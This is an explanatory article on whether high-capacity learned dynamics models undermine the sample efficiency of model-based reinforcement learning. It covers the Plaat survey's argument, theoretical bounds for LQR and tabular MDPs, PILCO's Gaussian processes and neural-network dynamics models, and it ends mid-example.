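# High-capacity networks and low sample complexity in learned dynamics models

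## The problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Programs have learned this way to play Go, to play video games from the screen image, and to make robots walk. Learning usually takes a great deal of experience, often millions of actions. One way to reduce this is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the program learns a model of how its surroundings respond and then practises inside the model, where a mistake uses only computing time.

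Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020) pointed to a difficulty with learned dynamics models in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*. Complex environments seem to call for a large neural network as the model, and large networks seem to need a lot of data, but the model was supposed to save data. Judging how serious this difficulty is requires some terms, most of which can be explained with the example of a simulated walking robot.

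### A walking robot

*Walker2D*, a standard test environment in the public software library Gymnasium, simulates a flat, two-legged figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. The aim is to make the figure walk to the right. The program that controls the figure is the agent, and everything the agent acts on (the body, the ground, the simulated physics) is the environment.

Time runs in steps of 0.008 seconds. At each step the agent reads the state, written s, which here is a list of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. The list omits how far the figure has travelled, which encourages a gait that works the same anywhere. The agent then picks an action, a, which is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each joint. The environment answers with a new state, s′, and a reward, r, a single number:

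r = 1 + (forward speed in metres per second) − 0.001 × (sum of the squares of the six action numbers)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, and the last term discourages effort. A figure that moves at one metre per second with every joint at full torque earns 1 + 1 − 0.006 = 1.994 for that step. A run, or episode, ends after 1,000 steps (eight seconds), or earlier if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees).

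A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems it is normally a neural network, here with 17 inputs and six outputs. The transition function, T, gives the probability Tₐ(s, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In *Walker2D* the physics determines the next state exactly, so that state has probability 1 and all others have 0. The only randomness is in small changes to the starting pose. On a real robot with worn gears and a slippery floor, the probability is spread over many possible next states.

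Greedily collecting reward at each step would be a bad plan, because a lunge forward pays well now and ends in a fall half a second later. So the agent tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds for the walker) counts for 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1%. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent gets from that state if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The states, actions, transition function, rewards and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, and solving one means finding the policy with the highest value.

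### Learning with and without a model

The agent is not given T, and model-free methods do not learn it. They run the policy in the environment, record the transitions (s, a, r, s′), and use them to adjust the policy or the estimates of Q. Then they repeat the process with the new policy. A walker trained this way can learn an excellent gait without being able to predict where its left foot will be in a tenth of a second. Two well-known model-free methods are Deep Q-Network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate Q, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

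Model-based methods put an extra stage in the middle:

1. Collect data. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the transitions. The first batch usually comes from random actions.
2. Fit the model. Train a network to predict s′ from s and a. This is ordinary supervised learning, since every stored transition is a question with its answer attached.
3. Plan or practise in the model, without touching the real environment.
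4. Return to the first step with the improved policy and collect more data.

The network in the second step is a dynamics model. Depending on its design, it predicts either one next state or a distribution over possible next states. A world model combines a dynamics model with parts that encode observations, such as camera images, and predict rewards. A rollout is a sequence of imagined experience produced by repeatedly using the model's predicted s′ as the next s. It can be any length, but errors can build up along the way.

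In the third step, a planner can try many action sequences in the model, execute the beginning of the best one, and plan again. Alternatively, a policy can learn from the model's predictions. *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) lists the main options: learning from individual predicted transitions, from rollouts that branch off real recorded states, or entirely from imagined experience. DayDreamer, which takes the last approach, trained a four-legged robot to walk directly on hardware. Some methods also use the real transitions twice, once to fit the model and once for a model-free policy update, an idea that goes back to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna system.

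The fourth step, collecting fresh data from the real environment, matters because the improved policy visits places that the old data did not cover. A policy can also come to rely on a mistake in the model, a problem called model exploitation, and training on the fresh data can correct that mistake.

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, ran this loop on video games with a system called SimPLe. Their model took the last four frames and the player's action and predicted the next frame and the reward. After a first batch of random play, they repeated the loop 15 times, with 6,400 real steps in each round. Between rounds of real play, the policy practised in the model, typically in 50-step rollouts that started from real recorded frames. In total, it took 15.2 million steps in the model and roughly 100,000 in the real game, a ratio of about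 150 to 1.

For walking robots, the ratio can be even more lopsided. The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, reports that each policy update uses 100 imagined steps in each of 4,096 parallel copies of the model, which is more than two hours of walking at the robot's 50 steps per second.

### What a real step costs

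Sample complexity is the number of real environment steps that a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. It excludes imagined steps and computing time, though computing time can be large for model-based methods. A method that needs fewer real steps has higher sample efficiency. The level of performance must be stated because a method may learn to shuffle in few steps but need far more than its rivals to learn to run.

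On a physical robot, real steps are slow and wear out the machine. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured attempts by a small home-built arm to move a cube into a tray and back again. The arm ran policies already trained on human demonstrations, so the figures describe the attempts themselves and not the speed of learning. In its first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, the arm succeeded in six of 11 attempts. A successful attempt took 18 to 40 seconds, while a failed one could run to the 48-second limit. Failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of motion, and a person had to step in once. Learning a manipulation skill from scratch takes far more attempts, and *WorldSample* (2026) identifies the burden of physical trial and error as the basic obstacle to reinforcement learning on real robots.

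At the arm's limit of 800 control steps in 48 seconds, a million steps would take about 17 hours of continuous motion, excluding resets and repairs. Games can run much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote a set of Atari games to run on graphics processors and reached at least a million steps per second on a single processor, compared with 280,000 to 360,000 for the fastest conventional emulators it tested. A PPO agent could finish 100 million steps of training from screen images in under an hour.

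Simulated robots such as *Walker2D* also take little compute to run, but researchers use them as stand-ins for real machines and count the steps as though they were hard to collect. They do the same with games. Kaiser and colleagues limited their agents to 100,000 steps per game, which became the benchmark known as Atari 100k, covering 26 games. Each chosen action lasts for four frames, so the limit comes to 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) compares this with the usual allowance of 200 million frames, which is 500 times as much and would take a person more than five weeks of nonstop play. Kaiser and colleagues chose the small limit with human players in mind, who can pick up an Atari game in minutes.

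### Dimension and capacity

The dimension of a state is how many numbers it takes to write it down. *RLZero* (2024) gives figures for the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated bodies. The suite's two-legged walker, which is different from Gymnasium's, has a state of 24 numbers. The four-legged body has 78, and a three-dimensional humanoid has 358.

The same bodies can also appear to the agent as camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so one image is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, 512 times as many as in the walker's list of joint positions and velocities. A still image also doesn't show motion, such as which way a leg is swinging, which is why Kaiser and colleagues gave their model four consecutive frames. In this field, "high-dimensional" mostly refers to problems with images or with bodies that have very many joints.

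Capacity is the range of functions that a network can fit. Researchers often approximate it by the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A simple linear model of Gymnasium's walker computes each of its 17 outputs as a weighted sum of 23 inputs (17 for the state and six for the action) plus a constant, which gives it 408 parameters. It can describe only dynamics in which every effect is proportional to its cause, so it cannot accurately model a foot striking the ground.

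The network Singh audited has about 1.4 million parameters, for a robot with a 45-dimensional state and a 12-dimensional action. The network's developers report pretraining it on 6 million transitions, which would take one robot 33 hours of continuous movement to produce.

### The argument of the 2020 survey

With these terms the difficulty that Plaat and colleagues described comes out as three premises and a conclusion:

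1. A learned dynamics model reduces the number of real samples that an agent needs.
2. High-dimensional dynamics need high-capacity networks.
3. High-capacity networks need many samples if they are to predict new situations well and avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training data closely while predicting new data badly.
4. So the saving from the first premise may be lost.

The first premise rests on reusing samples. According to the survey, a model-free method uses a sample once to improve the policy and then discards it, whereas a model-based method uses the sample to train a model that it can query repeatedly. For the model to be worthwhile, the survey adds, learning the transitions and rewards must be easier than learning the policy directly, and planning must be fast.

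The second premise depends on comparing deep neural networks with older techniques. Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts by comparing a new case with recorded ones, can learn simple dynamics from few samples and had worked on small problems such as swinging up a pendulum. But they struggle with complex dynamics that jump abruptly and do not scale to high dimensions, so deep neural networks are the remaining option.

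Plaat and colleagues support the third premise by pointing to the curse of dimensionality. As the number of dimensions grows, a fixed amount of data covers a smaller share of the possible states, and deep networks tend to overfit small datasets.

The conclusion comes from comparing N_free, the number of real steps a model-free method needs to reach some score, with N_model, the number a model-based method needs to reach the same score, including the data for fitting its model. The saving is N_free − N_model. The second and third premises together give a reason to expect N_model to be large in high-dimensional problems, and if it grows as large as N_free, the saving disappears.

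Plaat and colleagues present this as a problem to solve, not as proof that model-based learning fails. Their introduction describes the need for data as "potentially undoing the sample efficiency gains" and states the field's task as training a high-capacity model that predicts well from few samples. Most of the survey catalogues attempts to do so. The abstract is a little firmer, describing the need for many samples as "negating the potential benefit", but it too ends with a challenge to be met.

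In their follow-up article, *High-accuracy model-based reinforcement learning, a survey*, Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2023) again cautiously made nearly the same argument, that finding an accurate transition function "may itself suffer from high sample complexity". This time they also reported that some methods did achieve high accuracy at low sample complexity on typical benchmarks, although the methods still needed a lot of computing power and the results were often sensitive to the exact training settings.

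## Why learning the dynamics can save samples

The 2020 survey starts from the premise that a learned dynamics model reduces the number of real steps an agent needs. Researchers usually expect this because a single transition supplies more targets for fitting a model than for estimating a value, and because an agent can query a fitted model as often as it likes. Theorists have examined the premise in two settings simple enough for proofs, systems with linear dynamics and systems with a finite number of states.

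### Where the savings come from

Each recorded step of the simulated walker provides 17 targets for a model that predicts the next state, one for each number in s′. It provides only one target for a method that estimates values, which compares its estimate of Q(s, a) with the reward plus the discounted value of s′. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey from the standpoint of control engineering, makes the same count for any state dimension. With a 50-dimensional state, for example, each time step gives a model 50 equations and a value function one.

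The extra equations can help because the model doesn't need many more unknowns than Q. Suppose a system of the walker's size had linear dynamics and no noise. The linear model described earlier, without its constants, would have 17 × 23 = 391 unknown weights. Each transition gives 17 equations, so 23 sufficiently varied transitions would determine them all. If the reward were quadratic (built from squares and products of the inputs) and the policy linear, Q would also be quadratic, with 276 unknown coefficients. Each transition gives only one equation for Q, so the agent would need 276 transitions, 12 times as many as for the model.

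The other reason is that a model lets the agent reuse its real data. SimPLe, the Atari system described earlier, took about 150 steps in its model for every real one. These imagined steps contain no information beyond the real data and the assumptions built into the model, but they can help the agent make fuller use of that information. The agent can try an action it never took from a recorded state, or trace a reward back to the states that lead to it without visiting them again. An agent that stores real transitions and trains on them repeatedly can get some of the same benefits.

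### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of n numbers, the control u is a list of d numbers, and the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where A and B are fixed matrices (tables of numbers) and w is random noise. Each step has a cost, a quadratic function of x and u that typically penalises distance from a target and effort. The aim is to keep the total cost low. Many engineered systems behave almost linearly in their normal operating range, so the problem is less artificial than it looks.

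An engineer who knows A and B can compute the best controller exactly. It has the form u = Kx, where the matrix K comes from solving the Riccati equation, which is routine. This makes LQR a good test for learning methods, since the right answer is known and the only difficulty is that the learner doesn't know A and B.

Early comparisons relied on upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017) found that the bound for a model-free method was worse than the bound for a model-based one by a factor of the state dimension, and its experiments also favored the model-based method. Either bound might have been loose, so this comparison only suggested that the model-based method needs fewer samples. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019)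 settled the question in some cases by proving a lower bound on the model-free method's error, meaning a level the error cannot fall below.

They began with policy evaluation, which means estimating how good a given controller K is. In LQR the value of a state x is a quadratic function of x, so the task is to estimate one n × n matrix, P. Both methods use the same data, a single run of m steps under the controller.

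- The model-based method fits a matrix L that predicts each state from the one before (x′ ≈ Lx, where L combines the effects of A, B and K). It then calculates P from L with an exact formula, the Lyapunov equation.
- The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), skips L. The value of a state should equal the cost of the current step, measured relative to the long-run average, plus the value of the next state. Each step therefore gives one equation in the entries of P, and LSTD finds the P that fits all the equations best.

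Tu and Recht compared the expected squared error in P as m grows very large. The model-based error was always smaller. For one family of stable systems, it was at most proportional to n²/m, whereas the LSTD error was at least proportional to n³/m. LSTD therefore needs about n times as many steps to reach the same accuracy, which is 17 times as many, ignoring constants, for a system with the walker's 17-number state. The comparison even favoured LSTD, which was given the true average cost that it would normally have to estimate. Tu and Recht also proved that no estimator can improve on n²/m for this family by more than a constant factor.

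They then studied policy optimisation, the task of finding a good controller. The learner gets N separate runs of H steps each. The model-based method applies random controls, fits A and B by least squares, and solves the Riccati equation as though the fitted matrices were exact. The model-free method is policy gradient, the family that includes PPO. It adds random noise to the controls and shifts K towards the noise that preceded lower costs.

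Policy gradient is noisy because the cost that follows an action also depends on every other action and disturbance in the run. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected cost. Tu and Recht analysed three versions, supplying the exact value function or advantage function (how much better an action is than the policy's average) where needed. The table shows how much the cost of each method's controller exceeds the lowest possible cost, up to constants, for a simple family of systems. The last column uses n = 17, d = 6 and H = 100.

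| Method | Excess cost after N runs | Ratio to model-based | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | at most nd/N | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage function | at least nd²/N | d | 6 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function | at least Hn²d/N | Hn | 1,700 |
| Policy gradient, no effective baseline | at least H²n³d/N | H²n² | 2.9 million |

The factor of six is the fairest guide to how much a very good model-free method might lose, but it also favors that method, because computing an exact advantage function requires the dynamics. For this family too, no method can beat the model-based rate by more than a constant factor.

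The results hold under narrow conditions. The dynamics and the fitted model are both linear, so the model's error goes to zero as data grows. The usual objection to model-based methods, that a model of the wrong form leaves a permanent error, therefore doesn't apply. In the policy-optimisation result, the controls have no cost and the controller can cancel the state completely at every step. Tu and Recht chose such systems because policy gradient is guaranteed to converge on them. They compared particular algorithms and left a lower bound for all model-free methods on LQR to future work.

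The results are also asymptotic. They describe what happens as the data grow without limit, and an agent with 100 steps could fare quite differently. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a small dataset makes a slightly unstable system look stable, so a controller based on the learned model does not correct the instability. The survey's remedy is to estimate how wrong the model might be and design a controller that works for every system within that margin. This method has a guarantee for finite data. After a run of m steps, the controller's cost exceeds the best possible by a fraction that shrinks roughly as √((n + d)/m).

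### A table with more entries than samples

A linear model is small, so we can't use LQR to see what happens when a model has far more parameters than there are data. We can see this with finite state spaces. Suppose there are |S| states and |A| actions, where A now stands for the set of actions. The most general model is a table with the probability of every next state after every state and action, so it has |S| × |S| × |A| entries. This table can represent any dynamics on these states and actions, so it has the highest possible capacity.

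The simplest way to use it is the plug-in method:

1. For every state and action, ask a simulator for the next state N times.
2. Fill in the table with the observed frequencies. If 30 out of 1,000 samples led to state 7, enter 0.03 for state 7.
3. Find the best policy for the estimated table with any standard planning algorithm, as though the table were exact.

The usual goal is an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within ε of the best possible from every starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

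It would be natural to expect the method to need at least as many samples as the table has entries, and earlier proofs did need about that many. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, removed this requirement. They proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of samples that suffices is

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

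This number of samples grows in proportion to |S|, whereas the size of the table grows with |S|². It matches known lower bounds for accurate policies (ε up to 1), so no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

An example problem has 100,000 states and 10 actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. The highest possible value is 10, so the policy's value may be below optimal by up to a tenth of that.

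- Entries in the table: 100,000 × 100,000 × 10 = 10¹¹
- Samples: 100,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10⁹

Each state-action pair gets 1,000 samples to estimate 100,000 probabilities, so at least 99% of the estimates in its row are zero, whatever the true probabilities are.

The example shows only how the numbers scale. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives a version of the bound with an explicit constant. With a 5% chance of failure allowed, that bound is about 2.7 × 10¹³ samples here, which is more than the number of entries. With these settings, the bound falls below the number of entries only when there are roughly 35 million states or more. Constants in proofs of this kind tend to be loose, so the real requirement may be much lower.

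### Why a poor table can give a good plan

A planner never uses the entries one by one. To judge an action it needs only the average value of the states that the action leads to. The error that matters for a state s and action a is therefore a single number,

Σ [T̂ₐ(s, s′) − Tₐ(s, s′)] × V(s′)

where T̂ is the estimated table, T is the true one, and the sum runs over all next states s′. An opinion poll works in the same way. A thousand voters are enough to estimate a country's average opinion, whether it has one million inhabitants or 100 million, although the poll reveals nothing about most individuals.

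In the example, values range from 0 to 10, so their standard deviation is at most 5. The average of 1,000 samples then has a typical error of at most 5/√1,000, or about 0.16, regardless of the number of states. Small errors add up over the steps of a plan. Assuming the worst error at every step overestimates the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), here ten. The sharper result avoids this because the return as a whole has limited variance, so the next state's value cannot be highly uncertain at every step.

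The polling argument assumes that the pollster chose the question beforehand. A planner, however, computes V from the same samples it uses to judge actions, so its policy may favour states that look good only through lucky sampling. This is the simplest form of model exploitation. One could rule it out by proving that the table gives accurate values for every possible policy, but a straightforward proof brings back the |S|² requirement. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by imagining, for each state s, an altered problem in which the agent can never leave s and collects a fixed reward there. The values in the altered problem don't depend on the samples taken at s, so the polling argument applies to them. With a suitable fixed reward, they are also close to the values in the original estimated table, so the conclusion carries over.

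Their proof still needed at least |S||A|/(1 − γ)² samples in total, or 100 per state-action pair in the example. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lowered the threshold to |S||A|/(1 − γ), or 10 per pair. With fewer samples than that, no method can reliably do better than a random guess. The guarantee is very weak just above the threshold but improves steadily with more samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 40 samples per pair give ε = 5, and 1,000 give ε = 1.

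To prove this, Li and colleagues modified the plug-in method, either by adding tiny random amounts to the rewards to break ties or by accepting nearly optimal actions. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) showed that the plain method reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without these changes. Zurek and Chen then removed the extra logarithmic factors. They also reported gaps in the proof of a frequently cited lower bound from 2013 and proved a new one for methods that fix the number of samples for each pair in advance. Their upper and lower bounds match up to a constant.

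### Sampling at will

All these finite-state bounds assume a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. Nobody can repeatedly place a real robot in mid-fall with chosen joint speeds, and the robot must be able to run before it can collect data about running. The bounds therefore leave out exploration, the problem of reaching informative states.

The result still holds when the assumption is relaxed, at least for finite tables. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways of getting data: a simulator, online learning (where the agent has to act its way to each state) and offline learning from a fixed dataset. Model-based methods achieve the best possible sample complexity in all three, though they need more memory and computation. For offline data, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*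 (2025) also finds that the plug-in approach can work with far fewer samples than the table has entries, even when the estimated table as a whole is badly wrong. It needs more samples if the dataset seldom covers what the best policy would do.

### Dependence on structure

None of this proves that learning a model is better than learning values directly. In 2018, before the plug-in result, Sidford and colleagues reached the same rate, for ε up to 1, with a model-free method that controls the noise in its value estimates. Ordinary Q-learning, the basis of DQN, needs more samples. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for it with (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)³, which means ten times as many samples in the example, but adds that variance reduction can close the gap.

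According to Li and colleagues, the proofs for the variance-reduced methods apply only from about |S||A|/(1 − γ)³ samples, or 1,000 per pair in the example, whereas the plug-in guarantee holds from 10 per pair. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model-free method can be optimal at every sample size while keeping its memory advantage. Still, *World Action Planner* (2026) describes no information-theoretic gap overall, meaning that in a finite table a value-based method can in principle learn as much from the data as a model-based one.

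A tabular model doesn't generalise between states. What the agent observes in state 7 doesn't affect its prediction for state 8, so the estimated table is just the recorded data in another form. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) formalises this in a theorem for deterministic environments. It compares two ways of using a dataset to rule out candidate Q functions. One keeps every candidate consistent with the recorded rewards and next states. The other discards every model that contradicts the data and keeps only the Q functions that belong to the remaining models. The second set of Q functions is never larger than the first and is strictly smaller for some classes of models, but the two sets are identical for tables.

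Suppose an agent knows that a floor has the same friction everywhere, but not how slippery it is. The agent can learn the friction, and therefore the dynamics of the whole room, from a single slide in one corner. If the agent is learning values instead, that slide directly relates only the values of the places where it began and ended.

Young and colleagues tested this idea with neural networks in a three-by-three maze. The training data contained every possible move in mazes with one wall, but only the moves along the correct route in mazes with two walls. A DQN agent trained directly on these data chose wrong actions in the two-wall mazes, because it had no data on the alternatives there and applied what it had learned in the one-wall mazes. Another DQN agent, trained on the predictions of a simple network model, chose correctly. The model had learned that a move succeeds unless a wall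 is in the way, so it could predict the missing moves. When the two-wall data covered only the cell farthest from the goal, training on ten-step rollouts still worked, but training on one-step rollouts failed. With no two-wall data, every agent failed.

Structure in the environment can also help model-based and model-free methods equally. *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (Cui and Yang, 2020) studies environments in which K known features describe each state and action, and the transition probabilities depend linearly on them. If every pair's features are a weighted average of the features of a few anchor pairs, the agent has to sample only the anchors. The plug-in method then needs about K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, however many states there are. With K = 100, the example's 10⁹ samples would drop to 10⁵. But a model-free method had already achieved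 the same rate under the same assumption, for ε below 1, so this saving comes from the features and not from having a model.

The largest proven advantage is in environments with factored dynamics, where each part of the state depends on only a few other parts. In 2019, Sun and colleagues constructed examples where any model-free method needs at least about 2ᴴ samples for a task of H steps (about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps), while a model-based method needs a number that grows polynomially with H. They define model-free methods strictly, as those that can distinguish two states only if the states' optimal action values could differ, whereas a network like DQN reads the state itself.

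These proofs assume that the model can represent the true dynamics. Young and colleagues suggest that this may be a reasonable assumption for neural networks if their capacity is high enough.

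## When high-dimensional dynamics need a large network

A model can save samples only if it can represent the dynamics. The 2020 survey's second premise is that representing high-dimensional dynamics requires a high-capacity network. Much of the evidence comes from the limits of the main alternative, the Gaussian process.

### Predicting with error bars

To predict a new case, a Gaussian process compares it with the recorded ones. In a dynamics model, each input is a state together with an action, and the output is the change in one state variable over the step. A system with four state variables therefore needs four Gaussian processes. The comparison relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel. For two inputs p and q with a single variable, it is

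k(p, q) = σ² exp(−(p − q)² / 2ℓ²)

The number σ² sets how much the output varies overall. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before the output at one carries almost no information about the output at the other. If there are several input variables, each has its own length scale.

Suppose there is only one recorded transition, with output y at input p, and let σ² = 1 and the variance of the noise be 0.01. The prediction at q is then a bell curve with

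mean = k(p, q) × y / 1.01

variance = 1 − k(p, q)² / 1.01

At p the mean is 0.99y and the standard deviation is 0.1. One length scale away they are 0.60y and 0.80. Three length scales away they are 0.01y and 1.0, practically the same as with no data. With n transitions the formulas have the same form, but an n × n matrix of kernel values replaces the number 1.01.

The error bars widen away from the data, reflecting epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and goes away with more. The noise term represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment.

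A Gaussian process has very few numbers to fit. With four state variables and one control, each output needs five length scales, σ² and the noise level, which makes 28 numbers for the whole model. Its capacity grows with the data, because every new transition adds detail to the functions it can represent.

### Swinging up a pole in under 20 seconds

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, built a reinforcement learning method around such a model. The name stands for probabilistic inference for learning control. PILCO follows the model-based loop described earlier, running each new policy once on the real system before it refits the model. Inside the model, it improves the policy in two steps:

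1. Starting from the initial state, predict a distribution over states for every later step under the current policy. The input to each prediction is itself uncertain, so the exact result is intractable, and PILCO substitutes the bell curve with the same mean and variance.
2. Calculate the expected cost and its exact gradient, and adjust the policy until the cost stops falling.

The standard test is the cart-pole swing-up, in which a policy pushes a cart back and forth along a track until the pendulum hanging from it swings up, then balances the pendulum there. PILCO learned this on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of motion. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) reports that in simulation it solved the task in about 95% of runs after 15 to 20 seconds. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) reports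 a similar figure from a separate test, about four episodes or 16 seconds. The earlier methods in Deisenroth and Rasmussen's comparison, which also learned from scratch, needed at least ten times as much interaction.

The 2011 paper also covers two harder systems:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the policy | Trials | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 305 | 10 or fewer | about 20 s |
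| Cart with a two-link pendulum | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle (simulated) | 12 | 28 | about 20 | 20–30 s |

The unicycle has three times as many state variables as the cart-pole but needed about the same amount of data, partly because a linear policy was enough for its task of staying upright. Deisenroth and Rasmussen caution that data efficiency in high dimensions depends on how complex the dynamics and the controller are.

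The model's error bars were essential. When Deisenroth and colleagues reran the simulated cart-pole with only the mean prediction, the success rate fell from 94.52% to zero. Random pushes almost never bring the pendulum near the top, so early on the model has to extrapolate there. Without error bars, it predicts one arbitrary path far from the target, and small changes to the policy then make no difference to the cost. With error bars, the predicted states spread out until some of them reach the target. PILCO's cost function levels off far from the target, so a wide spread there has a lower expected cost than a narrow one, which leads the policy toward states where the model is uncertain.

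### Too much data and too many jumps

To make a prediction, a Gaussian process has to invert its n × n table. The computation grows with the cube of n, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as much computation. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximation that summarises the data with fewer points after only 300 transitions. For 700,000 transitions, the full table would have 490 billion entries and fill about four terabytes. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen identify this scaling as the obstacle to using PILCO on problems that need many trials, and they replace the Gaussian process with a neural network.

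The other weakness is contact. The squared exponential kernel assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, but a foot one millimetre above the floor keeps falling while a foot on the floor stops. A long length scale blurs the two cases together. A short one can follow the jump, but the model then needs data everywhere because each transition informs predictions only for nearby inputs. Khader, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Data-efficient Model Learning and Prediction for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks*, state that Gaussian processes with this kernel can't learn or predict through discontinuous dynamics, which occur at the most important moments of a walking robot's gait.

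### The step to medium-sized networks

Neural networks can handle large datasets and sharp changes, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (2018), they tend to overfit small datasets and then predict badly far into the future. The paper's remedy is an ensemble of networks that estimates uncertainty. Before 2017, model-based methods with neural networks had succeeded mostly on simple, low-dimensional tasks.

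Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, showed that an ordinary network could work on simulated walking and swimming. They used four bodies: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The network had two hidden layers of 500 units, which comes to about 296,000 parameters for the ant. Several design choices made it work:

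- The network predicts the change in the state, and the program adds this to the current state. Over a time step of 0.01 seconds the state hardly changes, so a network that predicted the next state directly could score well by copying its input and ignoring the action.
- Before training, they rescaled every variable to the same spread, so that large numbers such as velocities did not dominate the error. They also added a little random noise to the inputs and targets to make the model more robust.
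- They repeated the loop of collecting data and refitting the model, which they call data aggregation. For the half-cheetah they began with 10,000 random steps and added 63,000 steps over seven rounds, about 12 minutes of simulated running altogether. Training mostly on the controller's own data improved performance significantly, and it also let runs that began with little random data catch up.

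The controller used random shooting, a simple planning method that draws candidate action sequences at random. It executed only the first action of the best sequence before planning again. For the half-cheetah it drew 1,000 sequences of 20 steps, so the network made 20,000 predictions for every real action. Much longer plans did worse because the predictions drifted from the true motion. The controller also used the true reward formula, which an agent in a new environment would have to learn.

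The swimmer reached a good forward gait with a twentieth of the data that a model-free method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO, a predecessor of PPO), needed. The ant took 700,000 random steps (just under four hours of simulated time), 14% of the five million that TRPO needed for a steady walk. The same model could then steer the ant along any path without further training. TRPO still reached higher final scores, and the hopper shows why. It learned to hop two or three times within 10,000 steps and then stopped improving, because a short plan that rewards speed doesn't keep the body upright for long.

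Nagabandi and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They trained a small policy network to imitate the planner, then continued training it with TRPO. On all four bodies, this hybrid reached high scores with three to five times fewer samples than TRPO alone.

Nagabandi and colleagues compared their largest problem, which has 49 dimensions, with the largest they could find for PILCO, which has 11. The 49 apparently counts both the ant's 41 state variables and its eight action variables. PILCO's unicycle already had 12 state variables in 2011, or 14 dimensions with its two controls. Counting only state variables, the gap is 41 to 12, which is still large, and the ant's dynamics also involve friction and foot strikes. Nagabandi and colleagues knew of no earlier method based on Gaussian processes that had learned to walk under those conditions.

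This supports the second premise for Gaussian processes and linear models, but it is much weaker evidence about how capacity should grow with dimension. The networks for all four bodies had two layers of 500 units, so the swimmer's network, for a state of 16 numbers, had about 268,000 parameters, only a tenth fewer than the ant's. The experiments varied the length of training, the mix of data, the amount of initial data and the planner's settings, but not the size of the network, so a smaller one might have done as well.

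### Simple dynamics with a complicated solution

Dimension is a poor measure of how hard a function is to represent. Fifty separate masses, each on its own spring, have a state of 100 numbers, and a linear model with a few hundred nonzero weights describes their motion perfectly. A camera image of the simulated walker contains 12,288 numbers, but the walker's physical state has only 17, which is why many world models predict a compressed latent state instead of the image. Conversely, the best action can be a very complicated function of a single variable.

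Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed such a case. The state s is one number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

- action 0: s′ = 2s, dropping any whole part
- action 1: s′ = 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, dropping any whole part

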